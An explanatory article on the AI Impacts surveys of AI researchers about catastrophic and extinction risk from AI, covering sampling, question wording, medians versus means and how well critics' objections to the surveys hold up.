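# How skeptics dismissed surveys of AI researchers on catastrophic risk, and which objections hold up

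## What did the surveys ask AI researchers, and what did they answer?

Since 2016, people who publish research on artificial intelligence have answered survey questions about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Katja Grace and her research project AI Impacts ran the main series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median answer to such questions was 5 or 10 percent in every round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

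Prominent researchers and commentators have told the public to discount the surveys' numbers, arguing that few people answered, that worried researchers were more likely to respond, or that the questions were loaded. Others say that the answers were guesses, that AI researchers can't forecast, or that the figures serve somebody's interests. Most of these objections concern a particular step in the survey procedure, and they are hard to judge without knowing how AI Impacts finds its respondents and exactly what it asks them.

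### Who received an invitation

AI Impacts counts people as experts if they published at one of a few leading venues in the previous year. In the first two rounds, these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

A survey's sampling frame, the list of people it draws invitations from, determines whose opinions the results can represent. Here the frame is recent authors at the six venues, which is narrower than AI researchers in general. A doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, while a company researcher who has stopped publishing isn't counted. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think the sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at these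 venues.

The 2023 round is the best documented. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found e-mail addresses for 92 percent of them, 20,066 in all. The team put the addresses in random order and ran a small pilot, offering payment to the first 1,003 people but not to the next 1,003. After comparing response rates, the team offered everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The main invitations went out on October 15, and the survey closed on October 24.

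AI Impacts e-mailed each author individually, with an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards. It kept the invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. Because the list of addresses was fixed, the organisers could at least count the people who didn't respond. That isn't possible in an open online poll, where interested people pass a link to one another and nobody knows how many saw it.

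The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, depends on what one counts. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people answered at least one question. Of the 20,066 messages sent, 1,607 bounced or failed, and AI Impacts divides by the remaining 18,459 to get 15 percent. Dividing by all 20,066 gives 14 percent, and counting only the 95 percent of participants who finished would lower the rate slightly more. These small differences explain why more than one rate circulates for the same survey.

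The roughly 15,700 people with working addresses who never answered are cases of unit nonresponse, where an invited person doesn't take the survey at all. Item nonresponse is when a participant skips a question they were shown. The two raise different worries. People might ignore the e-mail because of their views about AI or the organisers, or because they were busy that week. Someone who skips a question has already seen the ones before it and may be reacting to the subject.

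The four rounds compare as follows.

| Fieldwork | Venues | Answers, out of those invited | Response rate | Extremely-bad-outcome question | Extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 answers | somewhat above the 2023 rate | median 5% | no such question yet |
| June to August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 of 4,271 | 17% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
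| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 of 20,066 | 15% | median 5%, mean 9% | general version: median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | the same six | 2,052 of 19,874; 1,580 analysed | 10% | – | general version: median 10%, mean 18.3% |

AI Impacts titled the 2024 results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its page for them confirms that number. The other 2024 figures in the table come from press accounts. Portfolio has the fullest set, and *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same month of fieldwork, median, mean (to the nearest percent) and response rate (about a tenth). Both outlets were reporting on one document and may not have checked it, so their agreement suggests that they copied the figures accurately but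 does little to show that the figures are correct.

According to Portfolio, the number of answers fell from 2,052 to 1,580 because the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 to get a response rate of 8 percent would be wrong, because the 1,580 excludes everyone invited by mistake, while the 19,874 still includes those of them who never replied. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

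### The wording of the questions

Two separate questions bear on catastrophe, and public discussion often blurs them.

The older one is the extremely-bad-outcome question, which has appeared in every round. Respondents are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then say how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The example given for the best outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example for the worst is human extinction.

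The extinction question first appeared in the 2022 survey, to find out what respondents had in mind when they assigned probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. Its three versions all begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time limit. The hundred-year version was new in 2023. The figures below are for 2023 and come from AI Impacts, except for the last column, which comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

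| Version | Cause and time limit in the wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances"; no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"; no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances"; "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

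The outcome in the question is broader than extinction, because it includes a future in which people survive but are permanently disempowered. The question doesn't define "disempowerment", so respondents had to decide for themselves how bad that would have to be. A headline that reports a 5 percent chance of human extinction leaves out the disempowerment part of the question.

The general version has no deadline and isn't conditional on HLMI arriving. A respondent who thinks machines will never reach that level can give a low answer for that reason, but has to set the doubt aside on the extremely-bad-outcome question, which is conditional on HLMI.

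Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so a consistent person can't rate it as more probable than the disaster from AI advances in general. Nor can they rate a disaster within a hundred years as more probable than one at any time. The hundred-year answers fit this logic, with a lower mean than the general ones, but the loss-of-control answers had a higher median and mean than the general ones. No respondent contradicted himself, because none saw both versions, but the result is a first sign that wording moves these numbers by some points.

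### Who got which question

By design, each participant saw only one version. The survey software picked it at random, so that about half of participants got the general version and about a quarter got each of the other two. Random assignment should give the groups much the same mix of opinions, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. It also keeps the survey short. AI Impacts has far more questions than anyone would sit through, including dates for 39 separate tasks, and participants spend about a quarter of an hour on their share. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents.

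Because each participant saw only some of the questions, the number of answers to any single question looks small next to the total. In 2022, with 738 participants, the two versions of the question then in use drew 149 and 162 answers. Item nonresponse covers only people who saw a question and skipped it, but the survey's critics have long taken such figures to mean that all the other participants declined to reply.

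Every participant, rather than a random subset, was asked the extremely-bad-outcome question, and 2,704 answered it in 2023. Nearly all participants therefore answered two questions about catastrophe.

### Median and mean

The 1,321 answers to the general version of the extinction question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent. People cite both figures.

If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent, the median is the middle answer in order of size, 5 percent, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, 16 percent. The person who answered 62 percent accounts for most of the gap. If that person had answered 99 percent instead, the mean would have risen to about 23 percent and the median would still have been 5 percent.

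The actual answers were skewed in this way, with many researchers giving low probabilities and a minority giving very high ones. The median better describes a typical respondent because a small group of extreme answers barely moves it. The mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight, so very high answers raise it in proportion to their size. Someone who wants to alarm people will quote the mean, 16 percent, and someone who wants to reassure them will quote the median, 5 percent. Both figures are accurate, but neither is the share of researchers who expect extinction, because every version of the question asked for a probability rather than a yes or no.

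The extremely-bad-outcome question had the same median in 2023, 5 percent, but a mean of only 9 percent. The respondents were the same, so the question's format probably contributed to the lower mean. Dividing 100 points among five outcomes may discourage very high answers for any one of them, though Grace and her co-authors don't test that explanation.

### What the answers looked like

Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. On average, respondents gave a 23 percent chance to an "extremely good" outcome, 29 percent to "on balance good", 18 percent to "on balance bad", 9 percent to "extremely bad", and the remainder to neutral. Yet 58 percent of all respondents, and 48 percent of the net optimists, gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the net pessimists, 59 percent gave the best outcome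 at least a 5 percent chance. A large share of the researchers thought it could go either way, which doesn't fit the usual picture of two camps, one cheerful and one doomed.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5 percent for the worst outcome in the 2016 round, and that median stayed the same in later rounds. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. Worry fell by two measures between 2022 and 2023, even as ChatGPT appeared and public alarm about AI grew. The mean for "extremely bad" went down from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

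In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general version of the extinction question was 10 percent, twice the 2023 figure. Portfolio gives the mean as 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2 percent. Of these, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

Respondents were only modestly more concerned in 2024 than in 2023, even though the median doubled. People asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half the respondents answer 10 or above. In 2023, 47 percent of those asked the general version of the question had already done so. Pooling the three 2023 versions, weighted by how many people answered each, also gives a share of about 47 percent, with a mean of about 16.6 percent. In the pooled 2024 figures,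 the share is 4 or 5 percentage points higher and the mean less than 2 points higher. Some of this rise may reflect who was surveyed, since the 2024 respondents were a new sample, drawn from authors who had published in 2023.

These opinions also date from December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts released them, so they don't reflect what researchers have concluded from the AI systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

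Only a small part of the questionnaire concerns catastrophe. Much of it concerns dates, and those answers have changed more. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecasts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the first round, by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. Portfolio reports 2042 for the 2024 round. Participants who were instead asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, gave much later dates of 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

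The share of respondents who want AI safety research to get higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 and then 70 percent in the next two rounds, and to 72 percent in 2024. But most respondents didn't favor slower AI progress. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current speed.

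## Who has dismissed these surveys, and when?

The first full public argument over a survey of this kind ran in MIT Technology Review in the autumn of 2016, before AI Impacts had published any ESPAI results. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was unhappy with press coverage of AI risk and blamed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had used surveys of AI researchers as evidence of when human-level AI might arrive. Etzioni ran his own poll and published the result on September 20 under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

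### The survey Etzioni rejected

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the later ESPAI definition. They asked by what year HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and how likely it was to be followed within 2 or 30 years by machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Their last question was about the long-run effect on humanity, and AI Impacts later used almost the same wording for its extremely-bad-outcome question.

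| Group | Answers, out of those invited | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "On balance bad" (mean) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
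| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends heavily on the mix of groups surveyed. The conference audiences, who supplied 115 of the 170 answers, put the combined chance of the two bad outcomes at 35 and 36 percent. The Greek association and the most cited authors put it at 19 and 21 percent. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the others. So there was good reason to distrust the pooled figure, though the paper points out the gap between the groups. The most cited authors' 8 percent for "extremely bad" is close to the 9 percent that ESPAI participants gave in 2023, despite the different definitions of HLMI.

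The invitation was also less neutral than the later ESPAI invitations. Müller and Bostrom told the 100 most cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, and gave its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They added that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of the 100 never answered.

An early dismissal came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his 1972 book against the claims of AI research, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference. He refused to take part, telling the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many people stayed away for his reasons, the answers would lean towards those who take HLMI seriously. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents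 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three responded. Two of them were from the group of most cited authors, and they expected HLMI sooner than that group did. This is the opposite of what Dreyfus's refusal would suggest, but three people are too few to settle much. The reported comparison also covers only dates, so it doesn't show how dangerous the non-respondents thought AI would be.

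### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, sent Etzioni's anonymous poll to 193 of its fellows, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The society honours fellows for sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years, so this group was far more senior than the ESPAI's. Eighty of them (41 percent) answered.

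The poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni considered anything past 25 years to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his standard 92.5 percent of the fellows agreed with him.

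Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", and was surprised that Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Etzioni would have counted Bostrom the same way, since Bostrom had written that the researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

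Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. Müller and Bostrom's results support this, since the most cited authors they surveyed typically gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Anyone holding those views in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could have used the same data to write that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

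Their main objection was that Etzioni had never asked whether superintelligence was a threat. The probability that superintelligence causes a disaster is the probability that it arrives, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it does. A question about dates only bears on the first. Two fellows who both expect superintelligence in 2060 would tick the same box, even if one thinks it would very likely end in catastrophe and the other thinks it would be harmless.

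If we assume that the 25 percent who said "never" see no danger from superintelligence, the other 75 percent could still hold any view of the danger, from none to certain disaster, and have given the same answers. Etzioni's results therefore fit an average risk estimate of anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. The poll does show that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, which matters for how urgent the problem looked. But people can worry about something decades away, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out with the example of climate change.

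Parts of Dafoe and Russell's case were weaker. They reported that more than half of the most cited authors saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. But "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe, and more than half of 29 people could be as few as 15. Dafoe was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led. None of this supports Etzioni's headline.

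Etzioni responded on November 2. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk need data. He didn't explain how a question about timing could measure danger. AI Impacts cites his article under a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, so the magazine seems to have changed the headline.

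### The later waves

The next round of criticism came in spring 2023, after campaigners made one number from the 2022 ESPAI famous. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said in their talk *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in Time. Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also used it in the New York Times, crediting it to over 700 top academics.

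The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim and found that it rested on 81 people, half of the 162 who had answered the loss-of-control version of the extinction question. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the sample, the wording and AI Impacts' funders as well as the quotation. In May, Sundin (2023) published *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* on the optimistic news site Warp News. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge called it "Worth reading" the next day, according to the article's Upcarta page (2023), which tracks who recommends it.

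The third wave came in January 2024, when AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey and headlines announced a 5 percent chance of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted several critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed the point of view of people worried about AI. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. In New Scientist, the philosopher Émile Torres questioned AI experts' record as forecasters.

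Like Dietterich, Margaret Mitchell hadn't taken part. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer strangers' e-mails asking her to do more work, so her absence wasn't a protest. Some critics of the survey did answer it, including Van Erven.

Others, like Etzioni, have responded with their own surveys. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded from its results that researchers mostly aren't concerned. By October 2025, the objections to the ESPAI were familiar enough that AI Impacts published answers to them before the 2024 results came out.

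Those results appeared in September 2026, during a much more prominent argument about AI risk. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's planned public share sale, as either a publicity blunder or deliberate fear marketing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, unnamed cynics suggested that big AI companies talk up the danger to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. These accusations concerned statements by laboratory staff and don't apply to an anonymous survey from December 2024, in which the staff of leading companies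 were probably underrepresented. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) used the new ESPAI figures to argue that the fear went well beyond a few vocal insiders.

The political writer Richard Hanania did take up the new figures. A quarter of the respondents had put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1 percent or less, while the highest answers reached 100 percent. Hanania argued that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that these experts can't agree on anything. He's right that the spread is enormous, and quoting only the median hides it. Still, about three quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1 percent or higher, which is substantial agreement about an outcome this bad.

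Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng often appear in lists of people who reject talk of extinction, but their best-known statements are about the risk, not the surveys. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers the probability effectively zero. Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Either may have commented on a survey in a post or interview. But their views on the risk aren't objections to the data, because a researcher can think the risk is negligible and still accept that the ESPAI accurately reports what other researchers believe.

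### Correcting a quotation, rejecting a method, rejecting the whole idea

Many of these articles mix three separate claims: that someone misquoted a survey, that the survey was badly done, and that people can't learn much about AI risk from such surveys.

Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* originally said that 5 percent of AI researchers believe the technology will lead to extinction. The editors later issued a correction explaining that the experts had given a median chance of 5 percent. They did not criticize the survey itself.

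In spring 2023, critics treated the survey much as they treated misquotations of it. Harris and Tegmark had reported an answer from half of 162 respondents as the view of half of all AI researchers, and Harari and his co-authors had attributed the claim to more than 700 people, most of whom had never seen that question. Both were wrong, but the median answer among people who did see the question was still 10 percent. A reader who learned from Techdirt that the claim was false could easily have concluded that the 10 percent figure was false too. Sundin made the same corrections and also rejected the sample, but he distinguished the survey from the misquotations better than most. He called the survey one data point among many, which people should neither ignore nor build their case on.

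Every survey has flaws, so a critic who rejects the method has to show that a particular flaw changed the answers, and in which direction and by how much. These are empirical questions that better data could settle.

Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and that society should pay for proper studies of each risk. Better survey data wouldn't answer this objection, because even if AI Impacts had surveyed every researcher with perfectly neutral questions, the result would still be a collection of opinions. But the objection gives no reason to think that AI Impacts misreported those opinions. Grace's answer to such critics was that it's worth having at least one survey that finds out whether researchers are concerned.

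### Five kinds of objection

The objections also differ in what they are about, and each kind needs something different to be true.

| Subject | Typical complaint | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Melanie Mitchell, Weiss-Blatt and Sundin: very few people. Margaret Mitchell: the wrong venues, and probably too many juniors | The people missing from the results hold clearly different views |
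| What was asked | Dietterich: the questions take the worriers' perspective. Van Erven: they name no mechanism for extinction | Neutral or more specific wording would produce clearly different answers |
| How people answered | Dietterich: respondents didn't analyse the risk carefully | The answers are mostly noise, or would change with more thought |
| What they know | Torres: AI experts forecast badly. Sundin: it's like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet is | Expertise in building AI adds nothing to a judgement about its long-run dangers |
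| Who benefits | Weiss-Blatt: the organisers and funders belong to a movement that worries about extinction | Those interests changed the sample, the questions or the analysis |

Only some of these objections, if true, would mean that the published numbers are too high. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, or if the wording led people to give higher estimates, the true median is lower than 5 or 10 percent. But if AI researchers are bad at forecasting, their estimates could just as easily be too low as too high, so that objection gives the public no reason to worry less. An objection about funding doesn't by itself imply that the numbers are too high or too low. Unless somebody falsified the data, a funder's interests can affect the results only through choices about whom to invite, what to ask and how to report the answers.

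## Did only a handful of people answer the extinction question?

The critics who fact-checked Tristan Harris in spring 2023 were right about the counts. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers for its 2022 survey, and 738 answered at least part of it. The general version of the extinction question got 149 answers, and the loss-of-control version got 162. Of those 162 respondents, 81 gave a probability of 10 percent or more. Harris based his public claim about what half of AI researchers believe on that result.

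Sundin divided 162 by 4,271 and reported that the question had "a response rate of 4 percent". The same division for the general version gives 3.5 percent. He also divided 162 by the 738 participants and called the result, 22 percent, low too. Weiss-Blatt used the 22 percent figure in Techdirt, along with 20 percent for the general version. But she wrote, more accurately, that AI Impacts had put these questions to only a small share of people, and she objected to the sample size.

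AI Impacts did not show the question to 4,271 people and have 96 percent of them refuse to answer. If it had, the 4 percent who answered would be very poor evidence of what the others think.

### Most participants never saw the question

Of the 4,109 people missing from the loss-of-control results, 3,533 never took part in the survey. Their absence could bias the results, because they may have stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions. The other 576 took part but didn't answer this version of the question, nearly all because they never saw it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the original results page, explains that participants received random subsets of the questions and that only some got one of the two extinction versions.

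Grace and colleagues report that, for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, over 90 percent of the people who saw any given question answered it. In 2022, 162 people answered the loss-of-control version of the extinction question, so if that rate holds, at most 180 people saw it.

Sundin's 4 percent is misleading because it includes people who never saw the question among those who declined to answer it. By the same method, if a school gave each of four versions of an exam to a quarter of its pupils, version A would have a turnout of 25 percent even if every pupil who was given it took it.

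Sundin didn't apply this reasoning consistently, either. The 4,271 researchers were a random half of the authors at the two conferences, because AI Impacts was sharing the addresses with another survey team. Sundin rightly didn't count the other half as people who had failed to respond. Chance had kept them out of the survey, just as it kept most participants from seeing the loss-of-control version.

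In 2023, AI Impacts received 661 answers to the loss-of-control version, four times as many as in 2022. Dividing by the 20,066 people invited gives a "response rate" of 3.3 percent, which is lower than Sundin's figure for 2022. But this rate depends partly on how many versions of the question there were. If AI Impacts had used ten instead of three, the rate for each would have been even lower, even if every researcher had behaved the same way.

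The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except that people who had taken certain earlier surveys got the questions they had seen before. Those questions had originally been assigned at random too, so this probably made little difference.

AI Impacts is partly to blame for the confusion. Its 2022 page gave the medians for the two extinction versions without saying how many people answered each. It also described the 738 responses as "some partial", which a reader could easily take to mean that hundreds of people had skipped the alarming questions. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts concedes that the 2022 write-up was terse and may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

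### How much does a sample of 162 matter?

Showing a question to a random subset of participants creates sampling error, meaning the subset may be a little more or less worried than the whole group. It doesn't create bias, because chance is as likely to pick too many worried people as too few.

When a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 81 of 162 people, *p* is 0.5 and the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. So if AI Impacts had shown this version to every participant who got that far, the share answering at least 10 percent would probably have been between 42 and 58 percent.

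That is imprecise, but it's enough to rule out a fluke. If only a quarter of participants had held this view, the odds of finding it in 81 out of 162 by luck would be less than one in a billion.

Weiss-Blatt contrasted the 81 people with the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world. But the size of the population hardly affects a survey's margin of error, which depends almost entirely on how many people answer. That is why pollsters can survey a large country by questioning about a thousand people. Citing the 81 alone is also misleading because the other 81 respondents gave less than 10 percent, and the same reasoning would imply that only 81 researchers in the world think the risk is that low.

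The table gives the margins for the 2022 and 2023 survey questions on catastrophe for which the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more is known. The last column repeats Sundin's calculation for each question.

| Question | Answers | Gave at least 10% | Margin of error | Answers divided by everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, loss of control | 162 | 50% | 8 points | 3.8% |
| 2022, extremely bad outcome | 559 | 48% | 4 points | 13.1% |
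| 2023, general | 1,321 | 47% | 3 points | 6.6% |
| 2023, loss of control | 661 | 51% | 4 points | 3.3% |
| 2023, hundred-year | 655 | 41% | 4 points | 3.3% |
| 2023, extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 38% | 2 points | 13.5% |

These margins only account for chance in which respondents saw which question. They don't account for any difference between the researchers who took the survey and those who ignored it.

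Small samples are a bigger problem when comparing two versions of the question. In 2022 the median was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the version about loss of control, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. AI Impacts suggested on its results page that the gap could be due to noise, since different people had answered each version, or to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. Sundin objected that Harris and others had picked the version with the higher number. That's a fair complaint, because with so few answers there was no good reason to report only the 10 percent figure.

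### Where "48 percent" came from

Some people quoted 48 percent instead of half, but that figure comes from a different question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a blog post from August 2022, reported that 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while 25 percent put the chance at zero. That question had 559 respondents, so the 48 percent represents about 268 people, more than three times the 81.

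The two figures come from different questions, but they are so close that one is easily mistaken for a rounded version of the other. The 48 percent comes from the extremely-bad-outcome question, which is conditional on HLMI and covers other disasters besides extinction, so it was wrong to quote it as a finding about extinction. The reply that only 162 people had answered didn't address that figure either, because it referred to a different question.

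Sundin did discuss the 559 answers, and he noted what the campaigners had left out, that respondents on average gave "extremely good" outcomes 24 percent and "extremely bad" ones 14 percent. He also counted 110 people who put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50 percent or more, against 50 who did so for an extremely bad one. In his summary, he then claimed that twice as many believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. This is the same kind of mistake as Harris's, because most of the 559 spread their probability more widely and gave neither outcome as much as 50 percent.

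### Did people quit when they reached the subject?

A better version of the objection is that unconcerned researchers may have been more likely to stop partway through the survey or skip the questions about catastrophe. The remaining answers would then overstate how worried researchers are. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because respondents chose for themselves whether to stop or skip questions.

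Participants skipped few questions in the 2023 survey. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and follow-ups that depended on an earlier answer. The most skipped question was about the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which 90.3 percent answered. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey.

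Near the end of the survey, 2,637 people, or 95 percent of all participants, gave a valid answer to some version of the extinction question. That is only 13 fewer than the 2,650 who finished. For the extremely-bad-outcome question, the figure was 97 percent. The software required people who saw that question to answer it before continuing, so the fact that everyone who continued had answered is weaker evidence than it sounds, since anyone who objected to the question had to leave the survey.

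Katja Grace calculated how much the missing answers could have changed the result in the worst case. Suppose 100 people start the survey, and the 5 who never answer are the least worried of all. They would have filled the five lowest places, so the true median of the 100 is at about the 45th of the 95 recorded answers, or roughly the 47.5th percentile. For the extinction question, Grace assumed that another 5 percent, again the least worried, had reached the end and skipped it, which moves the true median down to about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The answer at both percentiles was still 5 percent, because so many researchers had given exactly that answer. Her assumption for the extinction question was harsher than necessary, since only about 5 percent of participants were missing from it in total.

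Grace's calculation starts from people who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering any. If all of them, along with the participants who quit before the question about extremely bad outcomes, would have put the chance at zero, the share giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 48 percent, and the median would drop below 5 percent. It is very unlikely that they would all have answered zero. Those who answered nothing could see at most the first three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Many had probably left before reaching it.

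The 2022 round is more vulnerable to this objection, and Grace's FAQ doesn't include the same calculation for it. Only 536 of the 738 participants (73 percent) finished the survey. The extremely-bad-outcome question was meant for everyone, but 179 participants didn't answer it. If all 179 had answered zero, the share giving at least 10 percent would have been 36 percent instead of 48, and the median would have been between 0 and 5 percent.

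People abandon surveys for many reasons, and it's hard to believe that all 179 thought the risk was zero. Still, the share giving at least 10 percent on this question fell to 38 percent in 2023, when almost everyone finished. Some of that fall may have occurred because unconcerned researchers were more likely to quit in 2022 than in 2023. But the median was 5 percent in both years, so heavy dropout probably didn't produce the 2022 median.

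### After the larger rounds

The critics were right that "half of AI researchers" was inaccurate, since it referred to half of the 162 people who answered one version of one question. In Time, Max Tegmark left out loss of control and wrote that half of researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The general version of the question is closest to his wording, and its median answer was 5 percent. The 2022 sample was also modest, and a careful writer would have reported the number of answers with the result.

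The argument that hardly anyone answered was out of date by January 2024, when AI Impacts published the 2023 results. The three versions of the extinction question drew 2,637 answers, compared with 311 for the two versions in 2022. Roughly 340 people gave at least 10 percent on the loss-of-control version, up from the 81 Melanie Mitchell had counted in the 2022 survey. Across all three versions, the number was about 1,200. The larger sample produced nearly the same result as the 2022 survey, with 51 percent giving at least 10 percent on the loss-of-control version, compared with 50 percent before.

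Researchers can now use the larger round as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the general version of the question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023.

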